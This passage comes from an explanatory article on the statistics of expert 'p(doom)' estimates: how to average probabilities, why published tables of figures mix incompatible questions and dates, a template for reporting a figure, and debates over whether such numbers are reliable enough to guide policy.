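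The average conditional risk also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging Ana's 40% and Ben's 60% directly gives 50%, but dividing the average overall risk by the average chance of advanced AI gives 18% ÷ 40%, or 45%. *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew's philosophical survey of ways to combine people's probabilities, explains where such gaps come from and cites a theorem by Albert Madansky. The theorem implies that the two methods agree only if Ana and Ben assign the same chance to advanced AI, assign the same risk if it arrives, or one of them gets all the weight.

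A further theorem, by Howard Raiffa, shows that the 45% is an average with different weights. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, learning that advanced AI has arrived changes Ana's weight to

(0.5 × 60%) ÷ (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%) = 75%.

The weighted average is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. Elkin and Pettigrew think a shift like this can be sensible. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and the newspaper shows that it did. The one who thought a win was likely now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. The argument applies only partly to Ana and Ben. If advanced AI arrives, Ana will have been the better judge of how fast the technology moves, but that isn't much evidence that she is right about whether people can control it.

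Converting between dates causes the same problem. Suppose one person puts the risk of doom at a constant 50% per decade and another puts it at a constant 0.1%. Over the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100, these rates give total risks of 99.4% and 0.7%, which average 50%. Averaging the rates first gives 25% per decade, or 88% by 2100. The second method is wrong because a first decade without a catastrophe would be evidence for the optimist, so the average rate for the next decade should be lower.

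### Combining answers to the same question

If everybody has answered the same question, a reader can reasonably want one number for the group. There are three common ways to get it. The mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The median is the middle answer. The third method converts each probability to odds, *P* / (1 − *P*), and takes their geometric mean, which for *n* people is

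pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*),

and then converts the result back to a probability. The methods can give very different results, especially when some answers are tiny.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.0001% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.1%, 10% and 50% | 20% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 1% from nine people, 50% from a tenth | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
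| 0% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

If one person says 50% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 25%, and it barely changes if the low answer is 0.0001% instead. The geometric mean of the odds falls by a factor of about 30. If ten people answer and nine of them give the same low figure, the one answer of 50% has no effect on the median.

The mean and median of a set of p(doom) figures can differ greatly, because people's answers span many orders of magnitude. Among the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Among the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023, the mean was three times the median.

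### The case for the mean

The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains when the mean is right. Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. Suppose several experts give you a probability, one of them has taken everything into account, the others have nothing useful to add, and you can't tell which is which. Then the mean is the probability to believe. If the right answer is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, the probability of the event is about 25%. Nora, the forecaster invented earlier, used a weighted mean of this kind to calculate her overall risk from her figures with and without government intervention. One prominent advocate of the odds method also recommends the mean for models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions.

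The mean is also consistent across a set of outcomes. Here are Ana's and Ben's overall risks again, with both kinds of average:

| | Ana | Ben | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 12% | 4% | 8% | 7.0% |
| Another permanently bad future | 6% | 2% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Sum of the three rows above | 24% | 12% | 18% | 16.5% |
| Any of the three, averaged directly | 24% | 12% | 18% | 17.2% |

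The last two rows of the odds column should be equal, since they describe the same event, but they differ by 0.7 points. Rescaling the outcomes, together with the chance that none of the three happens, makes them add up, but the result then depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew show this with two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of a dry day. If the list of possibilities separates heavy rain from light rain, their combined chance of a dry day rises to 52%. With Ana and Ben, rescaling raises the chance of extinction from 6% to 6.1%. These distortions are small, but they will occur in any survey that asks about several kinds of doom.

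A third argument for the mean is about decisions. In a forum debate, one of its defenders imagined choosing between a sure gain of 10 and a chance of winning 500. One expert puts that chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth 25, so you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth only 5, so you should take the sure gain. If the second expert had said one in a billion, the geometric mean would lead you to turn down even a much larger prize because of one person who might be wrong. He thought that was crazy, and it is even harder to accept when the decision is whether to guard against a disaster.

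### The case for the geometric mean of odds

One attraction of the odds method is that it gives the same answer whether people combine their opinions before or after learning something new, provided they agree on how strong the new evidence is. Philosophers call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose one person's p(doom) is 0.1% and another's is 50%, and then an AI system causes a frightening accident. Both think such an accident is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by ten. That raises the first person's p(doom) to about 1% and the second's to about 91%.

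| | Combine first, then learn | Learn first, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 46% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 24% |

The gap in the first row is the one that Madansky's theorem describes, and Raiffa's weights explain it. The person who said 50% had considered the accident more than five times as likely as the other person had, so the 77% figure implicitly gives that person 84% of the weight. Whether this is desirable depends on whether one thinks the accident should change how much weight each person gets. An ordinary average taken after the accident would ignore how likely each person had thought it was.

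Some evidence also supports using the geometric mean of odds. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, and this method beat both the mean and the median. It also beat them in a test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Counting recent forecasts more heavily improved all three scores by more than changing the method did.

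It is hard to know how far these results apply to p(doom). They come from people who were learning from their scores on questions that resolved within a few years, many of them as yes, whereas no one has been scored on a forecast of extinction.

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and then watch different tosses. If the two geometrically combine their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, they reach exactly the beliefs of someone who had seen all the tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that this is weaker support for the method than it seems, because other formulas give the same result and the two could more easily tell each other what they saw. If they combine their beliefs about the coin's bias instead, the result points in the right direction, but as though they had seen only half as many tosses.

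They find that the ordinary mean is often close to right for the probability that the next toss lands heads. Suppose two people watch separate sets of 998 tosses of the same coin, and both begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One sees no heads and gives the next toss a 0.1% chance of landing heads. The other sees 499 heads and gives it 50%. Someone who had seen all 1,996 tosses would give it 25%, which matches the mean, whereas the geometric mean of odds is 3%. (One coin would almost never produce two such different runs by luck, so in practice both people should wonder whether they had been watching the same coin.) A p(doom), like a forecast of the next toss, is a single number about a single event, so this part of their analysis gives little support to combining p(doom) figures with the geometric mean of odds.

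### When no kind of average works

An average always falls between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer can lie outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start from the same probability, each finds separate evidence, and both end up at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence that cuts the odds to a third, so together the evidence cuts them to a ninth, and the right answer is 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence that triples the odds, and the right answer is 50%. Every method in the tables above would give 25% in both cases.

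If two people each give a p(doom) of 25%, their combined reasons could support a figure of 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on what probability each started from and whether their reasons overlap. If both have read the same books and talked to the same colleagues, 25% is probably about right. When people have already moved toward each other's opinions, averaging their figures counts some of those opinions twice.

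Using the median rather than the mean assumes that answers far from the middle are more likely to be mistakes than insights. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives one reason to favor the median. Random errors push an average toward 50%, because there is more room for error on that side. Someone who ought to say 1% can be too low by at most one point, but too high by as much as 99. The median avoids this bias, and arguably so does the mean of log odds. When most people consider an event unlikely, random error may therefore account for part of the mean.

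The same article recommends pushing a combined forecast away from 50% and toward 0 or 1. A common way to do this is to raise the pooled odds to a power such as 2.5, which turns a pooled p(doom) of 10% into 0.4%. The adjustment helps if a group has a record of being too cautious, but in the Metaculus test it made little difference or made forecasts slightly worse. No group has a record on extinction, so there's no way to tell whether a pooled 10% is too cautious or too bold, or whether the adjustment would improve it.

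Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* argued about whether to trust an outlier. One imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which is ridiculous. Another reader imagined the same ten estimates for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people base their estimates on how rare such a sequence should be, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers could be right about both.

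A skeptic might say that disagreements about p(doom) are like the lottery, and a worried researcher might answer that they are like the virus. Each thinks the other has missed something basic, so the assumption behind the mean, that one side is right and outsiders can't tell which, seems the most natural. But someone who thinks each side has part of the evidence could reasonably prefer to use the odds.

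### An online table with 39 rows

The widely read online table that gives Paul Christiano 50% listed 39 people in late 2026. Its entries can't be averaged as they stand, because only 16 rows contain a single number. Thirteen contain a range, and nine contain a limit, such as "above 0%" or "below 1%". Geoffrey Hinton's row contains two entries, 10–20% and "above 50%".

To average the column, one has to invent a number for each of the other 23 rows. This is what happens under three simple rules, using Hinton's 10–20%:

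| Treatment of the 23 rows | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 34% | 17.5% |
| Use the lowest value that each entry allows | 30% | 10% |
| Use the highest value that each entry allows | 48% | 50% |

The median can be 10% or 50%, depending on how ranges and bounds are converted to single numbers. Using midpoints can misrepresent what people said. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "above 0%", which would become 50%. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI, actually said 50%. Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" would become 55%. Holden Karnofsky's 10–90% would become 50%, although he was only describing which opinions he found unreasonable. Leaving out ranges and bounds is no better, because that removes both Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%) and the AI scientist Yann LeCun (below 0.01%).

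The geometric mean of odds fails here because the investor Marc Andreessen's entry is 0%, and a single zero makes the pooled figure zero whatever the other 38 people think. Very high figures cause similar trouble. The row for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%. Combining LeCun's 0.01% with Yampolskiy's lower figure by their odds gives 24%, and combining it with his higher one gives 99%. The arithmetic mean is 50% in both cases. Few people could say what would move them from 99.9% to 99.999999%.

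Even with 39 clean numbers, the average would combine answers to different questions. The table records some of the differences in notes on 13 of the rows. According to these notes, Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies if somebody creates artificial superintelligence, Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, Yampolskiy's range covers a hundred years, and the founder of 15.ai was allowing for human intervention. Anyone who copies only the main column into a spreadsheet loses these details.

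Irving, Christiano and Mostaque all appear at 50%. Irving's figure is conditional on superintelligence, Christiano's is a rounded 46% that includes futures in which most people survive, and Mostaque's has no note. The three could easily disagree about every row of Ana's table.

### When did they say it?

A separate problem is that the table's dates make some old figures look recent. Shane Legg gave his range in 2011, but the table dates it to May 2025. It dates Toby Ord's 10% to October 2023, when a news article repeated the figure from his 2020 book. Nine rows have no date.

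A reader who sorts the rows by date to see whether experts are becoming more worried would therefore count Legg's remark as a 2025 view. It appears near Dario Amodei's 10–25% from September of that year, and because their ranges overlap, the heads of rival laboratories seem to have thought alike. Legg may still hold the same view, but the row isn't evidence that he does.

People sometimes change their estimates by a lot. According to a note in the table, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to above 80% in two years. If an editor had found only the earlier figure, Hendrycks would appear among the moderates. An average of the whole column combines opinions formed before and after most of the progress people were trying to predict, so it isn't the average opinion in any year.

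Old figures can't always be replaced with new ones. Christiano's entry dates from spring 2023. In November 2026 he gave two new figures, one for a takeover on the fastest route to advanced AI and one for a disaster within one year. Putting either in his row would update the date but also change the question being answered.

### Lists as evidence

One forum analysis of how widely estimates of existential risk vary found a median of about 25% among the individual figures in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 list. It also reported that the median attendee of the 2026 summit put human extinction by 2100 at 25%. These matching medians don't confirm each other, because the summit's question included permanent disempowerment and the list mixed definitions. The analysis did point out a similar mistake in the list, which presented a survey result about the future losing much of its value as a probability of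 extinction.

Researchers do this as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper begins by stating that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. Shortly after, it gives three more figures in two neighboring paragraphs.

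| Figure in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "Around a 10% chance" | Extinction, with no date |
| Yoshua Bengio's 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", which for Bengio included people misusing it |
| 38% | The share of surveyed researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, assuming machines that outperform people at every task |
| Amodei's 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, with no date |

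The 38% isn't a probability of doom, though readers could easily mistake it for one. Scher and colleagues quote all three figures accurately and state the survey's condition, which is more than most lists do. They use the figures to show that concern about catastrophe is widespread in the field, and the differences don't matter much for that purpose.

Differences in what the figures count matter more when Scher and colleagues go on to argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They think humanity could probably survive wars, cyberattacks and other disasters that people cause with AI, and they treat permanent loss of control as a different and worse kind of danger. Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10–25% could consist partly or mostly of disasters that Scher and colleagues consider survivable, so neither supports a figure of 10% for extinction. One of the three sources they cite for the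 10% is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose extinction questions included disempowerment and had a median of 5% in two of the three versions.

But their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and could kill far fewer people. Even a 1% chance of extinction would be much higher than the risks those regulators accept.

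## Which comparisons are sound, and how should a figure be reported?

Even a single p(doom) limits what else the speaker can consistently believe. For one person at one time, with everything else in the question unchanged,

- P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)
- P(D by an earlier date) ≤ P(D by a later date)
- P(D) ≤ P(D | A), if D can't happen without advanced AI (A).

The last rule doesn't apply to every conditional figure. Someone's overall figure must lie between their figure with government intervention and their figure without it, but which of the two is higher depends on what they think intervention would do. A person who expected a treaty to drive AI development into secret military projects could give a higher overall figure than their figure for "if nobody intervenes".

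### What one figure implies about others

Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" is for extinction within a decade, so his answer to any broader question should also be above 10%. The median at the 2026 summit was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, which gives a lower bound for broader questions and an upper bound for narrower ones. The table shows the bounds implied by Hubinger's post and by the answer of an attendee who gave 25%.

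| The speaker's probability of | Hubinger | Attendee |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2036 | above 10% (stated) | 0–25% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2036 | above 10% | 0–25% |
| Extinction by 2100 | above 10% | 0–25% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | above 10% | 25% (stated) |
| Extinction or disempowerment at any time | above 10% | 25–100% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, if advanced AI arrives by then | above 10% | 25–100% |

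(The last row assumes that neither speaker expects these outcomes without advanced AI.)

The two columns overlap in every row, so logic can't settle which of them is more worried.

These limits apply to consistent beliefs, and people's answers sometimes break them, as the AI researchers did when they gave loss of control a higher probability than AI advances in general. If Hubinger now put the risk of disempowerment or extinction by 2100 at 8%, he would have to change at least one of his answers. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* defended numbers because people can check them against each other, which is hard to do with "likely" and "quite worried".

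### Comparisons that hold

Three kinds of comparison are safe if the people reporting them keep the question fixed:

- The same question put to the same kind of people in different years. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 can't come from new wording. It can still come from who replied.
- Groups within one survey. *Svenska Dagbladet* gave all 50 of its respondents the same outcome and date, so the gap between the three Chalmers professors at 60–80% and the colleagues who called the risk low is a real disagreement. The answers that Kestin and Soares collected at Harvard before and after the talk are comparable too.
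- One person's answers to one fixed question over time. The end date has to stay fixed as well. If someone gives doom by 2100 a probability *P*, of which *p* falls in the next two years, then surviving those two years should change the figure to (*P* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), which is never more than *P*. The passing of time can therefore lower such a figure but can't raise it, so a rise means that the person has changed their mind.

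Answers to different questions are sometimes comparable as well, but only in one direction. Call question W wider than question N if a consistent person must give W at least as high a probability as N. If X's answer to N is higher than Y's answer to W, then

X's answer to W ≥ X's answer to N > Y's answer to W ≥ Y's answer to N,

so X is more worried than Y on both questions.

Hubinger's figure passes this test against the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The panel was asked whether AI would directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI killed everyone in a decade, more than a tenth would die in at least one half of it, so the panel's question is wider than his, and with a 2050 deadline it is wider still. The median expert gave the wider event 2%. Hubinger gave the narrower one more than 10%, so he considers both more likely than the median expert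 does.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports another set of figures that can serve the same purpose. They come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems as forecasters. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Hubinger's floor is higher than all three figures.

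The test usually fails, because wider questions tend to get higher numbers. It fails for Hubinger and the summit attendee, whose 25% is for the wider question, and for all but two of the 30 mismatched pairs of figures that Ana and Ben could give an interviewer.

### A reporting template

A figure needs six pieces of information before others can compare it with other figures. Here they are for Ingrid, an invented researcher whose p(doom) is 15%.

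| What to report | Ingrid's figure |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. She doesn't subtract disasters that AI prevents. |
| Date | Before 2100. Loss of control counts when it happens, even if the deaths come later. |
| Assumptions | None. The figure allows for advanced AI never arriving and for how governments might respond. |
| Whose number | Her own independent impression, before allowing for other people's opinions |
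| How she obtained it | She multiplied a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 by a 25% risk if it does. Both inputs are her judgment. |
| When | March 2026 |

A newspaper could fit most of this into one sentence: "In March 2026 Ingrid estimated, from her own reasoning, a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, allowing for how governments might respond." Readers can work out that her probability of extinction by 2050 is at most 15%. Her inputs also imply that her estimate would be 25% if advanced AI were certain to arrive.

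Ingrid's 15% is below the summit's median of 25%, and the two figures are roughly comparable because she used the summit's outcome and date. The summit question didn't require AI to be the cause, so her answer to it could be a little higher. Speakers who want their figures to be comparable should use a question that a survey has already asked.

The "whose number" row helps prevent errors such as crediting Hubinger's 10% to Jacob Coxon, a mistake repeated in the Canadian article *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, from L'Express. The row about how someone obtained the number matters most for surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The panelists forecast what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the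 accompanying report gave as though it were the probability of the scenario. After a reader criticized this, the institute corrected the report to repeat the wording of the question.

Few reporters will print all six items. In 2023 Rob Bensinger made a more detailed chart of many separate views about AI, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls too complex for anything but an occasional survey. If there is room for only three items besides the speaker's name, they should be the outcome, the date and any condition attached to the estimate, because those determine which event the number describes.

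### Dropping the term, or splitting it

Isaac King thinks that people trying to reduce the risk should stop using "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which he labels "complete speculation", he lists four things the term can mean: death within 5–10 years, death within 80–200 years, death shortly after AGI, and death shortly after superintelligence. He says there are about ten more. Each raises different questions, such as whether language models can become AGI at all, or how hard it is to align a superintelligence, so people who don't say which they mean talk past each other. He recommends describing the exact events to people who understand probability and using ordinary language, such as "It's risky", with everyone else.

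One of his readers illustrated the problem with two people who both expect AI to disempower humanity but not to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says 90%. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he finds it acceptable and doesn't count it as doom, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice takes him to mean that humans will probably stay in control. They agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but someone comparing only their numbers would conclude the opposite.

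King's other arguments are about persuasion. He thinks that explicit probabilities strike most people as strange, and that p(doom) has become a badge of membership for people who worry about AI and an easy target for those who don't. He may be right, though his evidence is mostly arguments he has had on Twitter. But a fully specified probability would seem just as strange to the same people, so dropping the term would solve this problem only if speakers also stopped using numbers. "It's risky" doesn't state an outcome or a date either, but people are less likely to mistake it for a precise claim.

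A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more modest proposal of replacing p(doom) with two figures, p(AGI) and p(doom | AGI). This would distinguish people who reach the same 1% from opposite beliefs. Both figures would still need a date, a definition of AGI and a definition of doom. They also leave out what governments do. Another reader considered this a crucial omission because it makes p(doom) look fixed instead of something people can change. A third doubted that splitting one guess into two would make it more reliable.

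*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating a speaker's overall figure from the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. A critic replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly exaggerate the danger, and that listeners would mistake it for a forecast. One headline presented Marcus Williams's conditional 70% as a forecast. Reporting both figures together would make this mistake less likely.

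Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), partly because it isn't conditional on what people do and partly because people with the same number can have very different models of the problem. He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" This question brings out people's assumptions. One reader answered that the policy would be a permanent worldwide halt if AGI requires far more computing power than today's models, and that perhaps nothing would work if it takes only a cheap training run. But the answers would be hard to compare. Readers asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One asked how anybody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years.

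### Probability maps

Another proposal is to publish the reasoning behind a figure as a diagram. *It's Dangerous to Calculate p(doom) Alone, Take This* introduces a free program in which users connect claims as nodes and set the probabilities of the most basic ones with sliders. The program then combines these probabilities using AND, OR and NOT. In the discussion, someone suggested creating a node for each definition of doom and linking the ones a person accepts to a central p(doom) node. Alice and Bob would then have similar probabilities on the disempowerment node, but only Alice would link it to the p(doom) node.

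The program can't represent correlations between claims, so its results can be badly wrong when claims are correlated. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance, failure to align it 60%, and failure to keep unaligned AI under control 50%. If doom requires all three and they are independent, its probability is 15%. If whatever makes AI hard to align also makes it hard to control, the two failures could occur together as much as 50% of the time, which would raise the total to 25%. If they rarely occurred together, the total could be as low as 5%. The program's developer says it is a tool for expressing beliefs and doesn't provide evidence for them, and admits having had trouble building useful maps.

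Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a similar tool from 2026, a tree of possible futures with labels for the danger, the time frame, the author, and whether the figures are an inside or an outside view. These labels cover much of the template above. To compare people, the tree also calculates how far one person's total would move toward another's if they agreed about a single node. Such agreement can push the totals further apart. For example, if Ana accepted Ben's 60% risk from advanced AI but kept her own 60% chance that somebody builds it, her total would rise from 24% to 36%, further from his 12%.

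The main weakness is that everybody has to use the same branches. Readers complained that the tree asks whether a dangerous AI understands the danger it is causing, which some thought irrelevant, and leaves out how fast AI improves and how governments respond. The tree also comes with ready-made "worldviews" of prominent people, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. Herrington warns that those people haven't endorsed them, but a figure copied without that warning could easily end up in a list of quotations.

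### Is precision wasted?

Some critics think the exact number rarely matters. A reader of an article by the writer Richard Hanania commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, since either is high enough to justify trying to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* similarly argues that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to seek a pause in AI development, and that differences above that generally don't affect what to do.

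A difference between two estimates matters to a decision if the decision threshold falls between them. If the threshold is 5%, then 10% and 60% lead to the same decision, but 2% and 17% don't. Hanania reports that the middle half of answers in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers ran from 1% to 25%, so at least a quarter were well below 5% and more than half were above it. The size of the risk also affects how much a precaution is worth. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, and halving a 17% risk removes 8.5.

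Liron Shapira defends asking guests on *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), even though he thinks the difference between 30% and 70% hardly matters. He mainly wants to know whether someone's figure is roughly between 10% and 90%, and more than a third of his guests fall outside that range.

If the objection is right, mixing up two figures that are both above the threshold is harmless, because it won't change the decision. But a figure should still be reported with the outcome it refers to. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that preventing AI from killing everyone and preventing a slow loss of control in which nobody dies would plausibly require different measures, even if the two outcomes were equally likely.

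### Does a number claim too much?

A more serious objection is that nobody knows enough to give a number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a response to Hubinger's post, Gold (2026) argues that the public takes a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help technical people compare their beliefs, but he thinks researchers should warn the public without them.

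The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in a 2024 essay, republished in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics, but there is no reliable theory of AI catastrophe, so forecasters are left with subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to those who disagree. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

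Their objection is about reliability, meaning whether a figure is likely to be right, and filling in the template doesn't resolve it. Ingrid's 15% is completely specified but could still be far from the truth. Unreliable figures can be comparable, though. A nurse can tell which of two patients is hotter with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, identical surveys in two different years can show that researchers have become more worried, even if researchers have no special ability to foresee catastrophe. Conversely, King's complaint about ambiguity would apply even if every forecaster were accurate.

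A p(doom) estimate that is good only to within a factor of ten still rules out some values. One of King's readers argued that these estimates are no better than that, so any p(doom) is compatible with almost anything. If that factor applies to the odds, an estimate of 10% becomes a range from about 1% to 53%. This range includes both sides of a 5% threshold but excludes 0.01% and 99%.

A risk that is hard to estimate can still be large. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that critics who say nobody can estimate p(doom) are confusing what people can know with what can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to distrust low figures as much as high ones.

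Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that researchers' guesses are worth collecting even though they are probably not reliable forecasts. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true, but the surveys show that it is false. This argument holds even if every estimate is wrong, because it uses the answers as evidence of what researchers believe and requires only that they answered sincerely.

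Grace's other reason is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already depends on some view of the benefits and harms, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can avoid forecasting by avoiding numbers. It doesn't show that a minister should treat 5% and 10% as different findings, and Grace doesn't claim that it does. She says people should treat the figures as rough estimates, and that the best response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

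Harford suggests a way to make some of the forecasts more reliable. Tetlock's method is to define an event objectively, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happens, which doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to check. But the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also covers much smaller losses, down to a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and people will be able to see whether those happen. A forecaster who is right about the small disasters could still be wrong about extinction, which may happen in a different way.
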